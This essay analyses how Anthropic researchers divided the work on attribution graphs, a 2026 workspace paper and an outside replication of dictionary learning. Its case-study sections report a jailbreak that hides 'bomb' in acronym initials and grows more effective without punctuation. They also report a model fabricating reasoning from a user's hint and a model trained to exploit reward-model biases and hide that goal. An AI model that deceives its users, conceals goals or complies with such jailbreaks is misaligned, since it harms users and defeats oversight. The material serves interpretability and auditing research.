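The two papers list the same people, and only the first six names are in a different order. The methods paper lists Ameisen, Lindsey, Pearce, Gurnee, Turner and Chen, while the results paper lists Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen, Chen, Pearce and Turner. The order is identical from Craig Citro in seventh place to Joshua Batson, the corresponding author, in last. The methods paper marks Batson and the first seven as core contributors and singles out none of them. The results paper also has a mark for a lead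 contributor, which presumably belongs to Lindsey, since he is the only one of the eight without a core mark there.

The change in author order suggests that Ameisen contributed most to the method and Lindsey most to the results, and that Gurnee contributed more to the results and Pearce more to the method. It can't show what each person did. Splitting the work into two papers also allowed two people to be first author of work that the whole group shared.

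### What the team built once

| Step | What the team built once | What investigators repeated for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Train the CLT | One large CLT per model | Nothing |
| Build the replacement model | The method for putting the CLT in place of part of the model | Corrections for the prompt, which software computes |
| Compute the graph | The attribution method | A run for each prompt and output |
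| Prune the graph | The algorithm and its default thresholds | Sometimes, tagging nodes to keep |
| Read the graph | The interface and the feature pages | Following paths and labelling features |
| Group supernodes | A grouping function in the interface | Every decision about what belongs together |
| Test by intervention | The technique and some general validation | Choosing features, layers and strengths, and judging the effects |

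Most of the human judgement is in the last three rows. A made-up acronym shows how the steps connect. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to know how the model 18L completed the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

### Training the transcoder

Language models of this kind contain two sorts of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers (short for "multi-layer perceptron") process the information at each position. The CLT replaces only the MLP layers. At layer $\ell$, its features read the residual stream $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$:

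$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The CLT then predicts the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Each matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that the features of layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. As with an SAE, training penalises both prediction errors and feature activity.

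Models often amplify the same signal in many consecutive layers. A simpler design than the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), with a separate transcoder for each layer, therefore produces a near-duplicate feature at each of those layers. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, the graph from per-layer transcoders included a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed them into features in the first layer. The average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

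The team therefore spent computing time once to save every investigator some reading time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model, would take roughly 210 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. A CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Anthropic's largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, and the team trained it on about 16 billion tokens.

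CLTs also need specialised engineering. The team spreads the features over many chips, which have to combine their partial predictions for every batch. Each chip does as much arithmetic as it would for per-layer transcoders, but the traffic between chips is multiplied by the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues advise anyone training a CLT to spend more time on network operations, and list two possible optimisations they had not implemented.

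The engineers relied on early trials in the graph interface to decide how many features should be active at once. They aimed for the low hundreds per token because the trials had given readable results in that range. So a version of the interface must have existed before the team finished training. The largest CLTs averaged 88 active features per token for 18L and 235 for Haiku.

Projects that share a CLT also share its mistakes. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this, so if the real model works that way, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, makes a more general case against the design. It describes a two-step circuit whose output a CLT can reproduce perfectly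 in one step. It argues that the penalty on feature activity rewards such shortcuts, so CLTs will tend to miss features in the middle layers.

The post's authors were still adding case studies to support the claim, and it isn't clear how often this happens in a commercial model. If they are right, the problem affects every investigation that uses a CLT. Ten case studies showing short, simple mechanisms would then be weaker evidence than they appear, because they all depend on the same tool.

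### A replacement for each prompt

Once the CLT is ready, the team can replace the MLP outputs with its predictions and run the result as a *replacement model*. With the largest CLT for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because the team kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Still, a replacement model whose top prediction differs that often is a poor basis for a case study.

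For each prompt, the software therefore builds a *local* replacement model. It measures the CLT's error at every layer and position and adds the missing amount back. It also copies the original model's attention patterns for that prompt, which determine which earlier positions the model draws on. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach their answer in the same way.

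A graph built from the copied attention patterns can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attends to that word because the word before it was also "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph did not explain how the model picked out the correct option. The researchers report many cases in which this made the graphs essentially useless. A more skilful investigator could not have fixed those graphs, because the shared method left out the information.

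### Computing and pruning the graph

The graph has nodes for the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the likely outputs. When the attention patterns and a few other quantities are held fixed, the weights of the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its total input. The software computes these weights by working backwards from one node at a time, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, it can start at the output and extend the graph only from the most influential nodes.

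Pruning requires a measure of how much each node matters to the output, including its effects through other nodes. The software takes the absolute size of every arrow and rescales the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies along each path. If one feature supplies half the input of a second feature, which supplies 40 percent of the input of the output, that path counts for 0.2. With the rescaled arrows in a matrix $A$, the sum over paths of every length is

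$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the software keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the arrows responsible for about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one arrow in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they picked them by hand to keep the graphs manageable. They also show how different node thresholds change the graph for another invented acronym. Completeness is the fraction of the input to the important nodes that the graph accounts for.

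| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.95 to the default removes more than three quarters of the nodes and reduces completeness by about a fifth. That seems sensible when a person has to read the result, and a common default gives different investigators comparable starting points.

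Lindsey and colleagues added a manual step before the final pruning of the graphs in the results paper, tagging key nodes so that the software would keep them. This made the published graphs easier to explore, but they already reflect the researchers' opinion about which nodes are important.

### Reading and grouping

The pruned graph for the "DAG" example contains three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, the word's features promote features for saying its first letter in the right position, and these promote features for saying "DAG". An investigator finds such paths by clicking through the nodes in the interface, which shows texts on which each feature is active, output tokens it makes more likely, and its connections to other nodes.

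Three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the initial D matters for this acronym, so the researchers merged the three into one supernode. A different grouping might make more sense for a prompt about digital cameras.

Even a simple group like "features for saying a certain word" is hard to define once for all prompts. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also seemed to become more specific as the CLT grew. So although a larger CLT captures more of the model's computation, it can leave investigators with more grouping to do by hand. Ameisen and colleagues describe this grouping as labour-intensive and likely to lose information.

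Labels can also be wrong, as the team found when it studied addition. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could plot exactly which ones activate a feature. The plots revealed many mistakes in labels based on text examples. The researchers had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They had no equivalent check for topics like refusals, where nobody can list every possible input, and they suspect their labels there are worse.

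The team also tried to make some of this reading reusable. Two features have a fixed connection strength, or *virtual weight*, which is the same on every prompt. A map of these weights would let researchers work out a connection once and use it in every case study. But with millions of features, many pairs that are never active together have large virtual weights by accident. The team tried to filter these out by weighting the connection $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how active the two are together:

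$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many texts. The name stands for "target-weighted expected residual attribution". Many more of the top connections made sense after this correction. The correction handles suppression badly, because a feature that reliably switches another one off will rarely be active at the same time. The map worked well for addition, where the team could restrict it to features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. But the researchers generally found such prompt-independent connections hard to understand, so they still did most of the interpretation case by case.

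### Testing by intervention

In a test, the investigator picks a supernode, a strength and a range of layers. The software changes the output of the supernode's features within that range, holds the attention patterns fixed, and runs the rest of the original model. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one supernode at a time. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the supernode for saying "DA" in the right place, as expected from the graph.

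These choices give investigators a lot of freedom. Reversing the supernode for saying "A" hardly affected the output at normal strength and had an effect only at five times that strength. The researchers explain that this supernode contains one feature, while the one for saying "D" contains six. They also chose the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output. They call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc and the validation very coarse. With this much room for adjustment, a result in the predicted direction supports a mechanism only moderately. Correctly predicting the size of the effect would have been much more convincing.

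The team tested its graphs for 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn and comparing the effect on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is encouraging but probably somewhat inflated, because the intervention technique nearly forces direct effects to agree with the graph.

The researchers also disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the results. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The changes became less similar over further layers. This suggests that short chains in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones, but an investigator still has to test the particular chain.

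### Why the authors rate the interface so highly

Both Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues had already used transcoders to compute attribution graphs for single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues list several technical differences from that work, including cross-layer features, error nodes and a more global way of pruning. Lindsey and colleagues also rank the interface among their main advances over the earlier work, because they see interpretability as "ultimately a human project" and think a method is useful only to the extent that people can understand and trust its results.

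The claim about the interface is plausible, but it rests on the team's own experience, because nobody compared investigators who had the interface with investigators who did not. The team expects that the rest of the pipeline would still yield insights with per-layer transcoders, or even with the model's raw neurons, which would make the most expensive component replaceable. The interface seems harder to replace, because people would probably struggle to follow paths through tens of thousands of arrows without a good display.

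The internal version has panels, which the team calls widgets, in a grid that researchers can rearrange. This made it easier to try new ideas and to show anything from dozens to thousands of features. Anthropic published a simplified version with an open-source licence. It is suitable for inspecting already labelled graphs, but it lacks some of the analysis tools that the team used for its own exploration.

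### Credit for the common work

Judging only by the headings in the contribution statements, the interface has the same standing as the method, which fits the authors' opinion of the interface. "Infrastructure and Tooling" also has its own heading.

Some of the people who prepared the method are listed on the team's earlier notes. In October 2024, Lindsey, Adly Templeton and colleagues presented crosscoders, a relative of SAEs and transcoders that can represent features spanning several layers, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Lindsey, Templeton, Jonathan Marcus and Tom Conerly were core contributors, and Batson and Chris Olah were the other two authors. In January 2025, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a piece on better ways to train dictionaries, by Conerly, Hoagy Cunningham, Templeton, Lindsey, Basil Hosmer and Adam Jermyn.

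These nine people all signed both attribution-graph papers. Only Lindsey and Batson are among the eight core contributors to *Circuit Tracing*. Templeton and Conerly, the only core contributors to the 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, are not marked as core contributors in 2025. The notes don't cover contributions to the later papers, and some of the nine may have moved on to other work. But the core marks alone leave out most of the people who had developed the kind of dictionary the 2025 papers depend on.

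## How were the separate case studies shared out?

The results paper by Lindsey and colleagues contains ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku or a variant of it. The first, about Dallas and Austin, also introduces the method, and readers can take the others in any order. The contribution statement covers all ten under one heading, the sections have no bylines, and the authors write "we" throughout. The closest thing to an individual voice is the apology "sorry Josh!", which the authors added after asking Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, the corresponding author, to show how it handles questions about lesser-known researchers.

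How independently people could work depended on what each case study needed from the shared tools, other case studies and people outside the project.

| Investigation | Behaviour | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop reasoning | Naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas | The model goes through an internal "Texas" step, alongside a direct shortcut |
| Planning in poems | Finishing a rhyming couplet | Features for possible rhyme words become active before the line begins and shape the whole line |
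| Multilingual circuits | Giving the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese | The three languages share features for the meaning, and separate features select the language |
| Addition | Adding numbers, including sums hidden in tables and citations | The same addition features work in very different contexts |
| Medical diagnosis | Suggesting which symptom to ask a patient about | Features for a likely diagnosis are active before the model has named it |
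| Hallucination | Answering or declining questions about people | "Can't answer" features are on by default, and familiar names suppress them, sometimes wrongly |
| Refusal | Declining to advertise a dangerous mixture of cleaning products | General "harmful request" features collect input from features for particular harms |
| Jailbreak | Partly complying with a disguised request for weapon instructions | The model spells out the key word without first representing it, and then tends to refuse only at a new sentence |
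| Unfaithful reasoning | Writing out steps for a maths problem | Graphs can separate real calculation from guesswork and from working backwards from a user's hint |
| Hidden goals | Exploiting flaws in the training process | Features for the goal are active in every dialogue tested, whatever its topic |

### The common form of a case study

In most cases, the researchers pick a prompt and one token of the answer to explain, then apply the shared pipeline to that token, from graph to intervention. For refusals, they picked the word "I" because Claude usually begins a refusal with "I apologize". Several cases finish with a contrasting prompt or a test on a larger sample.

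The rest of the paper is similarly divided by case. The review of related work has a paragraph for every case except hidden goals, and the list of open questions has one for each of the ten. This layout would suit a team that had split up the cases, since whoever studied poems could also cover the literature on planning without waiting for anyone else.

The drawback is that someone working on only one case cannot see patterns across cases. Lindsey and colleagues noticed, for example, that the model often stores important information on line breaks and punctuation. In the poem case, it stored candidate rhymes on the line break. In the refusal case, "harmful request" features were often active on the line breaks after the user's message.

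### Planning in poems, from prompt to intervention

In the poem case, Lindsey and colleagues wrongly expected Haiku to improvise, writing most of a line before looking for a word that both rhymed and made sense. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and took the most likely token at every step. The second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

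The researchers then computed a graph backwards from "rabbit". Some of the most important features were active much earlier, on the line break before the second line. Features active on the word "it" activated features for rhyming with its sound, which activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". Those features then promoted the final word.

To test this, the team changed features at the line break, kept the second line up to "starving", and looked at how the model finished the line.

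| Change at the line break | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2%, "crab, it" 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3%, savage 3% |
| Suppress both and add "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% |
| Suppress rhyming with "it" | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5% |
| Suppress rhyming with "it" and add rhyming with "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

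These results fit the graph well. Without "rabbit", the model used the other candidate. Without the rhyming features, both candidates dropped below a tenth of their normal activity, and the model chose animals that don't rhyme with "grab it". The team took the "green" feature from a different poem, and it is an ordinary feature for the word "green" with no special connection with planning.

The interventions were very strong, though. The team suppressed features at minus 10 or minus 15 times their normal activity and added "green" at 15 times its maximum. An intervention that strong might produce "green" wherever the team applied it, so they repeated it at each position in the text. It had an effect only at the line break, which is probably the best evidence in this case study that the model uses the line break to prepare the rhyme.

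The team computed a second graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line, and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line changed from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". So the planned word affected the words leading up to it as well as the ending.

The team also had the model write the entire second line, sampling about 500 versions for each condition. Without any intervention, 34 percent of the lines ended in "habit", 34 percent in "it" and only 22 percent in "rabbit". The published couplet, which ends in "rabbit", comes from always taking the most likely token. Suppressing "rabbit" cut its share to 2 percent, but "habit" also fell, to 26 percent, while "it" rose to 44 percent. In the test on the last word, "habit" had taken over when "rabbit"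 was suppressed.

Adding "green" worked better when the model could write the whole line. The model then ended 73 percent of lines in "green", although the team had added the feature at only five times its maximum. When the line was already written up to "starving", the three likeliest endings with "green" totaled 41 percent, even though the team had added the feature more strongly. That difference makes sense if the model builds a line around a planned word, since few sensible lines end in "starving green".

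Finally, the team added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems and reported that the model ended its line with the added word in 70 percent of cases. It is unclear how strictly they counted, because one of the published successes for "rabbit" is the line "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which suggests a rabbit but ends with "hare".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. The CLT may have missed such features in the other half, or the model may not always plan. The case study shows that Haiku can choose a rhyme in advance, but it doesn't establish how often it does.

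### What the other cases needed

The medical case probably needed the least beyond the shared tools. In the main prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Lindsey and colleagues found active features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never mentions it. When they suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about a poor appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. They also describe graphs for three more prompts, but in one, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, they could not tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses. One person with the interface and some medical knowledge could plausibly have done most of this work.

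The multilingual case needed more data and a second model. Its shared supernodes contained 27 features, of which 20 were active on all three versions of the prompt. When the team replaced features for "antonym" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt, though the features all came from English text. The team used six times the normal activity, but the switch happened at about four times in each language.

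To find out whether such sharing is common, the researchers collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For the sets of features $F_1$ and $F_2$ that were active anywhere in two versions of a paragraph, they measured

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

and compared the result with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers. The overlap was larger in Haiku than in the research model 18L, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. This comparison was possible only because the team had also trained a dictionary for 18L, so the methods paper supplied part of the evidence for this case.

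The addition case also continued work from the methods paper, which had already explained how Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers now asked where else the model uses the same features. They read text examples for a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and found it active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where nobody had written a sum. One citation was to a 1995 article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year can be found by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The shared interface displayed the examples, but a person still had to work out why an addition feature would be active in a citation.

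For the refusal case, the team computed graphs for 200 harmful prompts from a public benchmark and found several dozen features that were influential in many of the graphs. They also noticed that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. This supports their idea that the model learns about separate harms in pretraining, and that later training connects these to a general response. An investigator with only one finished dictionary could not have made that comparison.

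A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. The one in this study hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words. The investigators could draw on the methods paper's analysis of acronyms and on the study of refusals. They needed several graphs for a single answer because the model behaved differently at the hidden word, in the rest of the first sentence and at the start of the next one. The graphs suggested that the model usually refuses only when it starts a new sentence, so the team asked it to leave out punctuation, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. But much of the mechanism seems to run through attention, which the shared method does not explain.

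The hallucination case ran into a different problem with the shared tools. Most interventions supported the graph, but one did not. The graph predicted that activating the "unknown name" features would make the model decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, and the model did not decline. Lindsey and colleagues use this as an example of a graph that may not match the real model. They add that such failures were uncommon across their cases, which somebody who had worked on only this case could not have known.

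In the unfaithful reasoning case, by contrast, the investigators more or less knew what they were looking for. They asked the model for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, and told it what answer a person had got by hand. The graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to find an intermediate step that would lead to it. When the team changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On a problem it could solve, the model always computed the intermediate square root correctly and reached the right answer despite a misleading hint. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the prompts with a clear guess in mind made this easier than a real audit, in which nobody knows what is wrong.

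### What the time estimates leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that reading a graph takes one to two hours, with the key mechanisms visible in under ten minutes. This estimate applies to graphs that work and excludes follow-up validation. They say starting a new research project from scratch would take far more time.

These estimates are the authors' impressions, not measurements from timed trials. Elsewhere in the paper, Lindsey and colleagues ask readers to imagine one of their published graphs at ten times the size and without labels. Understanding such a graph can take one of their researchers over an hour, and graphs for longer prompts may be impossible to understand. This roughly matches the estimate of one to two hours, but it is a less cheerful description of the work.

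The figures are also for one successful graph, but the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts. If every attempt took one to two hours, each success would take four to eight hours of reading. The real time could be lower, because people can abandon a hopeless graph early, or higher, because they may spend longest on the graphs that make the least sense. A case study also usually contains more than one graph. The poem case has two for the carrot couplet alone, followed by interventions on the last word, the middle of the line, the whole line and 25 other poems.

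The estimates also leave out training the CLT, building the interface and thinking of a prompt worth studying. The authors warn that the interface takes some time to master. For a group that wants to study one behaviour in one model, this preparation might well be the largest part of the work.

The shared tools can save a lot of work within a case study. Without them, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that detects one concept in a model's activity. To find planned rhymes with probes, Lindsey and colleagues would have had to suspect planning, when they were expecting improvisation. They would also have needed a collection of poems by the model and classifiers that predict the last word of the next line. Testing a guess this way is slower, so each wrong guess would have wasted more time.

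### Hidden goals and the people who made the case possible

The hidden-goals case depended most on people outside the author list. Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein had developed the model it examines, a variant of Haiku. The model's secret goal was to exploit biases in *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training.

To create the model, Marks and colleagues first trained it on data that included fictional documents describing these supposed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit only some of the biases, but it began to exploit the others as well, which suggests it had learned the general goal. They also penalised it during training for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal this goal when asked.

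Lindsey and colleagues could not reuse their main cross-layer transcoder for this case study, so they trained another with 10 million features. Its training data included the fictional documents but no dialogues between a user and an assistant. One feature represented the biases described in the documents. In a test on 100 short questions and statements, this feature was active on all 100 when they were formatted as dialogue, but on only one, a request for a poem, without that formatting. The researchers had expected the goal to become active only where it was relevant.

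Suppressing this feature and several related ones changed the model's behaviour. The probability that the model would add a rhyme about the poem it had just written fell from about 48 percent to 12 percent. After listing top law schools, the model advised users to call the emergency number in 42 percent of 50 samples and to vote in 56 percent. With the features suppressed, those shares fell to 6 percent and zero. The evidence was weaker when the model was asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. It answered "chocolate" mainly through other paths, apparently because training had made this a fixed habit, but suppressing the features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

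Marks and Treutlein supplied the model being studied, and they also knew its goal and which behaviours training had rewarded. Lindsey and colleagues had helpful conversations with both, and this knowledge made it much easier to recognise the important features. The case therefore shows that the method can trace a known goal, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question whether the method would find subtler goals that no training document describes so directly.

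Siddharth Mishra-Sharma had trained sparse autoencoders on the same model, which the authors call "enabling work". Mishra-Sharma, Marks and Treutlein are not among the 27 authors, though Marks also commented on an early draft. In 2023, however, Yifan Wu was listed as an author when his only credited contribution was importing a public dataset. Marks and Treutlein could take credit for the model elsewhere, but counting only the authors still leaves out people without whom this case study could not exist.

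### One tool and many experiments again in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues. They argue that a language model has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, while most of its processing runs automatically. They compare this set to the "global workspace" in a theory from neuroscience, where information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

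The shared tool was a new one, the *Jacobian lens*. It estimates which words a model is ready to say, now or later, because of its activity at a given point. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}_{t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the lens for that layer is the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{x}^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial \mathbf{x}^{\ell}_{t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how a small change at position $t$ affects the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ covers many positions in 1,000 prompts, so the result reflects the model's general tendencies rather than its use of a concept in one text. To read the model's activity, a researcher multiplies it by this matrix and applies the model's usual last step to get a ranked list of tokens. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply,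 the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

With the lens, the early part of the work takes much less effort than it did in 2025. The lens requires no dictionary, and its output is already in words, so nobody has to label thousands of features. It is also cruder, because it gives only single tokens, does not show how concepts relate to one another, and sometimes produces lists that the researchers can't make sense of.

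| | Results paper, 2025 | Workspace paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 27 | 16 |
| Lead and core contributors | 8 | 3 |
| Main shared tool | A CLT with 30 million features | One matrix per layer |
| Data for making the tool | About 16 billion tokens | 1,000 prompts |
| What researchers read | Graphs and feature pages | Ranked lists of tokens |
| Investigations | Ten largely independent cases | Many tests of one central claim |

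The author list comes from Liang (2026), *【DL輪読会】Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a slide deck for a Japanese reading group. It marks Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and Jack Lindsey as core contributors. Seven of the 16 authors also co-wrote the 2025 papers. Sofroniew did not, but he gave feedback on a draft of them. Similarly, two outside readers of the 2023 paper later joined the 2024 project. Of the nine people credited on the team's notes about dictionaries from before the 2025 papers, only Lindsey and Batson co-wrote the new paper. This is consistent with the new method not needing a dictionary, though the others may have been busy with different projects.

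Gurnee and colleagues also combined a common tool with separate experiments. They used one interactive display throughout, much like the graph interface of 2025. With the lens, they tested whether the model can report the contents of its workspace, hold a concept there on request and use it for reasoning. Other experiments covered changes during training, the auditing of misaligned models and the layers in which the workspace operates. The audits again depended on specially trained models, including one that caters to biases in reward models. On that model, the lens produced the words "reward" and "bias".

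The experiments depend on one another more than the 2025 case studies did. If the study of medical diagnosis had failed, Lindsey and colleagues could have left it out without affecting the one on poems. The workspace claim, however, needs several properties to hold for the same set of representations, so a failed test of reasoning, for example, would have weakened the whole argument even if the test of reporting had succeeded. The people running these experiments therefore had to agree early on what would count as a workspace, which is easier in a smaller group.

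All 16 authors are people, but readers can infer little from this about how much work AI models did, because a byline would not show whether researchers had Claude write code, sort results or draft text. Even in 2025, Claude translated the paragraphs in the multilingual case, which readers learn from a remark in the text.

The workspace project also involved outside experts before publication. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces invited comments from specialists in several fields, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. With Jean-Pierre Changeux, they had developed the workspace theory that inspired much of the project. This made them unusually well qualified to test the comparison with the brain, but it also gave them a stake in the theory.

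In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchanges with Lindsey in late May and early June 2026, about a month before publication. Anthropic's report was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions. Dehaene and Naccache italicized their discussion of findings made after their first draft, so readers can see which results arrived during the exchange.

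## How did outside groups divide the work of replication?

Anthropic had also sought outside comments in 2023, and that time one commentator repeated the main experiment. Bricken and colleagues invited several researchers they had already discussed early results with to comment, and included a section for comments and replications in "Towards Monosemanticity". The section's only entry summarises a longer post, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic.

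### One person repeats the 2023 experiment

Nanda trained the autoencoders, read the features, did the analysis and wrote it up by himself. He could do this because the original paper's 24-person team had already found an algorithm that worked, and because a suitable one-layer model was freely available. Training took about 12 hours on one graphics card. Members of that team also advised him to avoid putting many tokens from the same text into one training batch.

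| | Bricken and colleagues | Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | One layer, 512 neurons | One layer, 2,048 neurons |
| Text it learned from | The Pile | 80% web text, 20% Python code |
| Features in the main dictionary | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Training data for the dictionary | 8 billion tokens | 2 billion tokens |

The core result held up. To find out how much of the layer his autoencoder had captured, Nanda put its output in place of the layer's real activity and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. If $L$ is the model's average prediction loss, the share recovered is

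$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the layer set to zero. The autoencoder recovered 92 percent. That is a little less impressive than it sounds, because a constant average, which contains no information about the text, already recovers 25 percent.

Nanda's evidence that the features are interpretable is weaker. Six of the first eight ordinary features he checked seemed interpretable, including one for headlines and one for phrases such as "and I". He says he did not study this rigorously, and even if the eight were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to nearly all. He also left out the features that were hardly ever active, which he could not interpret and which made up around 60 percent of the dictionary. His replication therefore supports the claim that a dictionary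 contains many interpretable features, but it can't confirm Adam Jermyn's scores for the typical feature.

Nanda also made several new findings, including one about how many neurons a feature involves. He measured how much of each ordinary feature's direction comes from its largest neuron and how much from the next nine. Only about 4 percent of the features were mostly one neuron, and another 4 percent were mostly two to ten. The other 92 percent were spread over many more, which surprised him. If he is right, researchers could not have found most of these features by studying neurons one at a time or in small groups. But he could not rule out that the autoencoder adds noise and that the true features involve fewer neurons.

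An autoencoder uses one direction to detect a feature and another to write it back. Hoagy Cunningham and his collaborators had forced the two directions to be the same, while Bricken and colleagues had let them differ. Nanda also let them differ and found a median similarity of only 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction), so letting them differ apparently helps training.

The strangest finding was that nearly all of the rarely active features detected the same direction. Of these features, 97.5 percent had a similarity above 0.95 with their average. A second autoencoder with a different random starting point learned the same direction. When Nanda prevented an autoencoder from using it, a new cluster formed in another direction. He tried several ways to work out what the original direction meant and mostly failed.

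Two readers of the post took this further with the autoencoders he had released, so neither had to train anything. One compared the weights with Anthropic's plots and suggested that these features were dying. Training pushes a useless feature to be active as rarely as possible, and if one direction achieves this best, all the useless features will converge on it. That would explain why the same direction appeared when training began from a different starting point, and why the texts that activated it made no sense. Nanda found the argument fairly persuasive, though nobody in the exchange reported testing it. The other reader used the same weights to show that the ordinary features overlap more than random directions would.

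Working alone also had a disadvantage, since a colleague on a larger team might have caught a bug in Nanda's code before publication. The code failed to keep the feature directions at a fixed length, and he warns that this may have affected his other results. He also used a simpler method of resetting dead features than the original paper did. The original paper's main dictionary had far fewer rare features than his, about 7 percent, but the model, the data, the resetting method and the bug could each have caused the difference. The counts are also hard to compare because Bricken and colleagues counted features active on fewer than one token in a million, while most of Nanda's rare features were active on roughly 3 to 10 tokens in 100,000.

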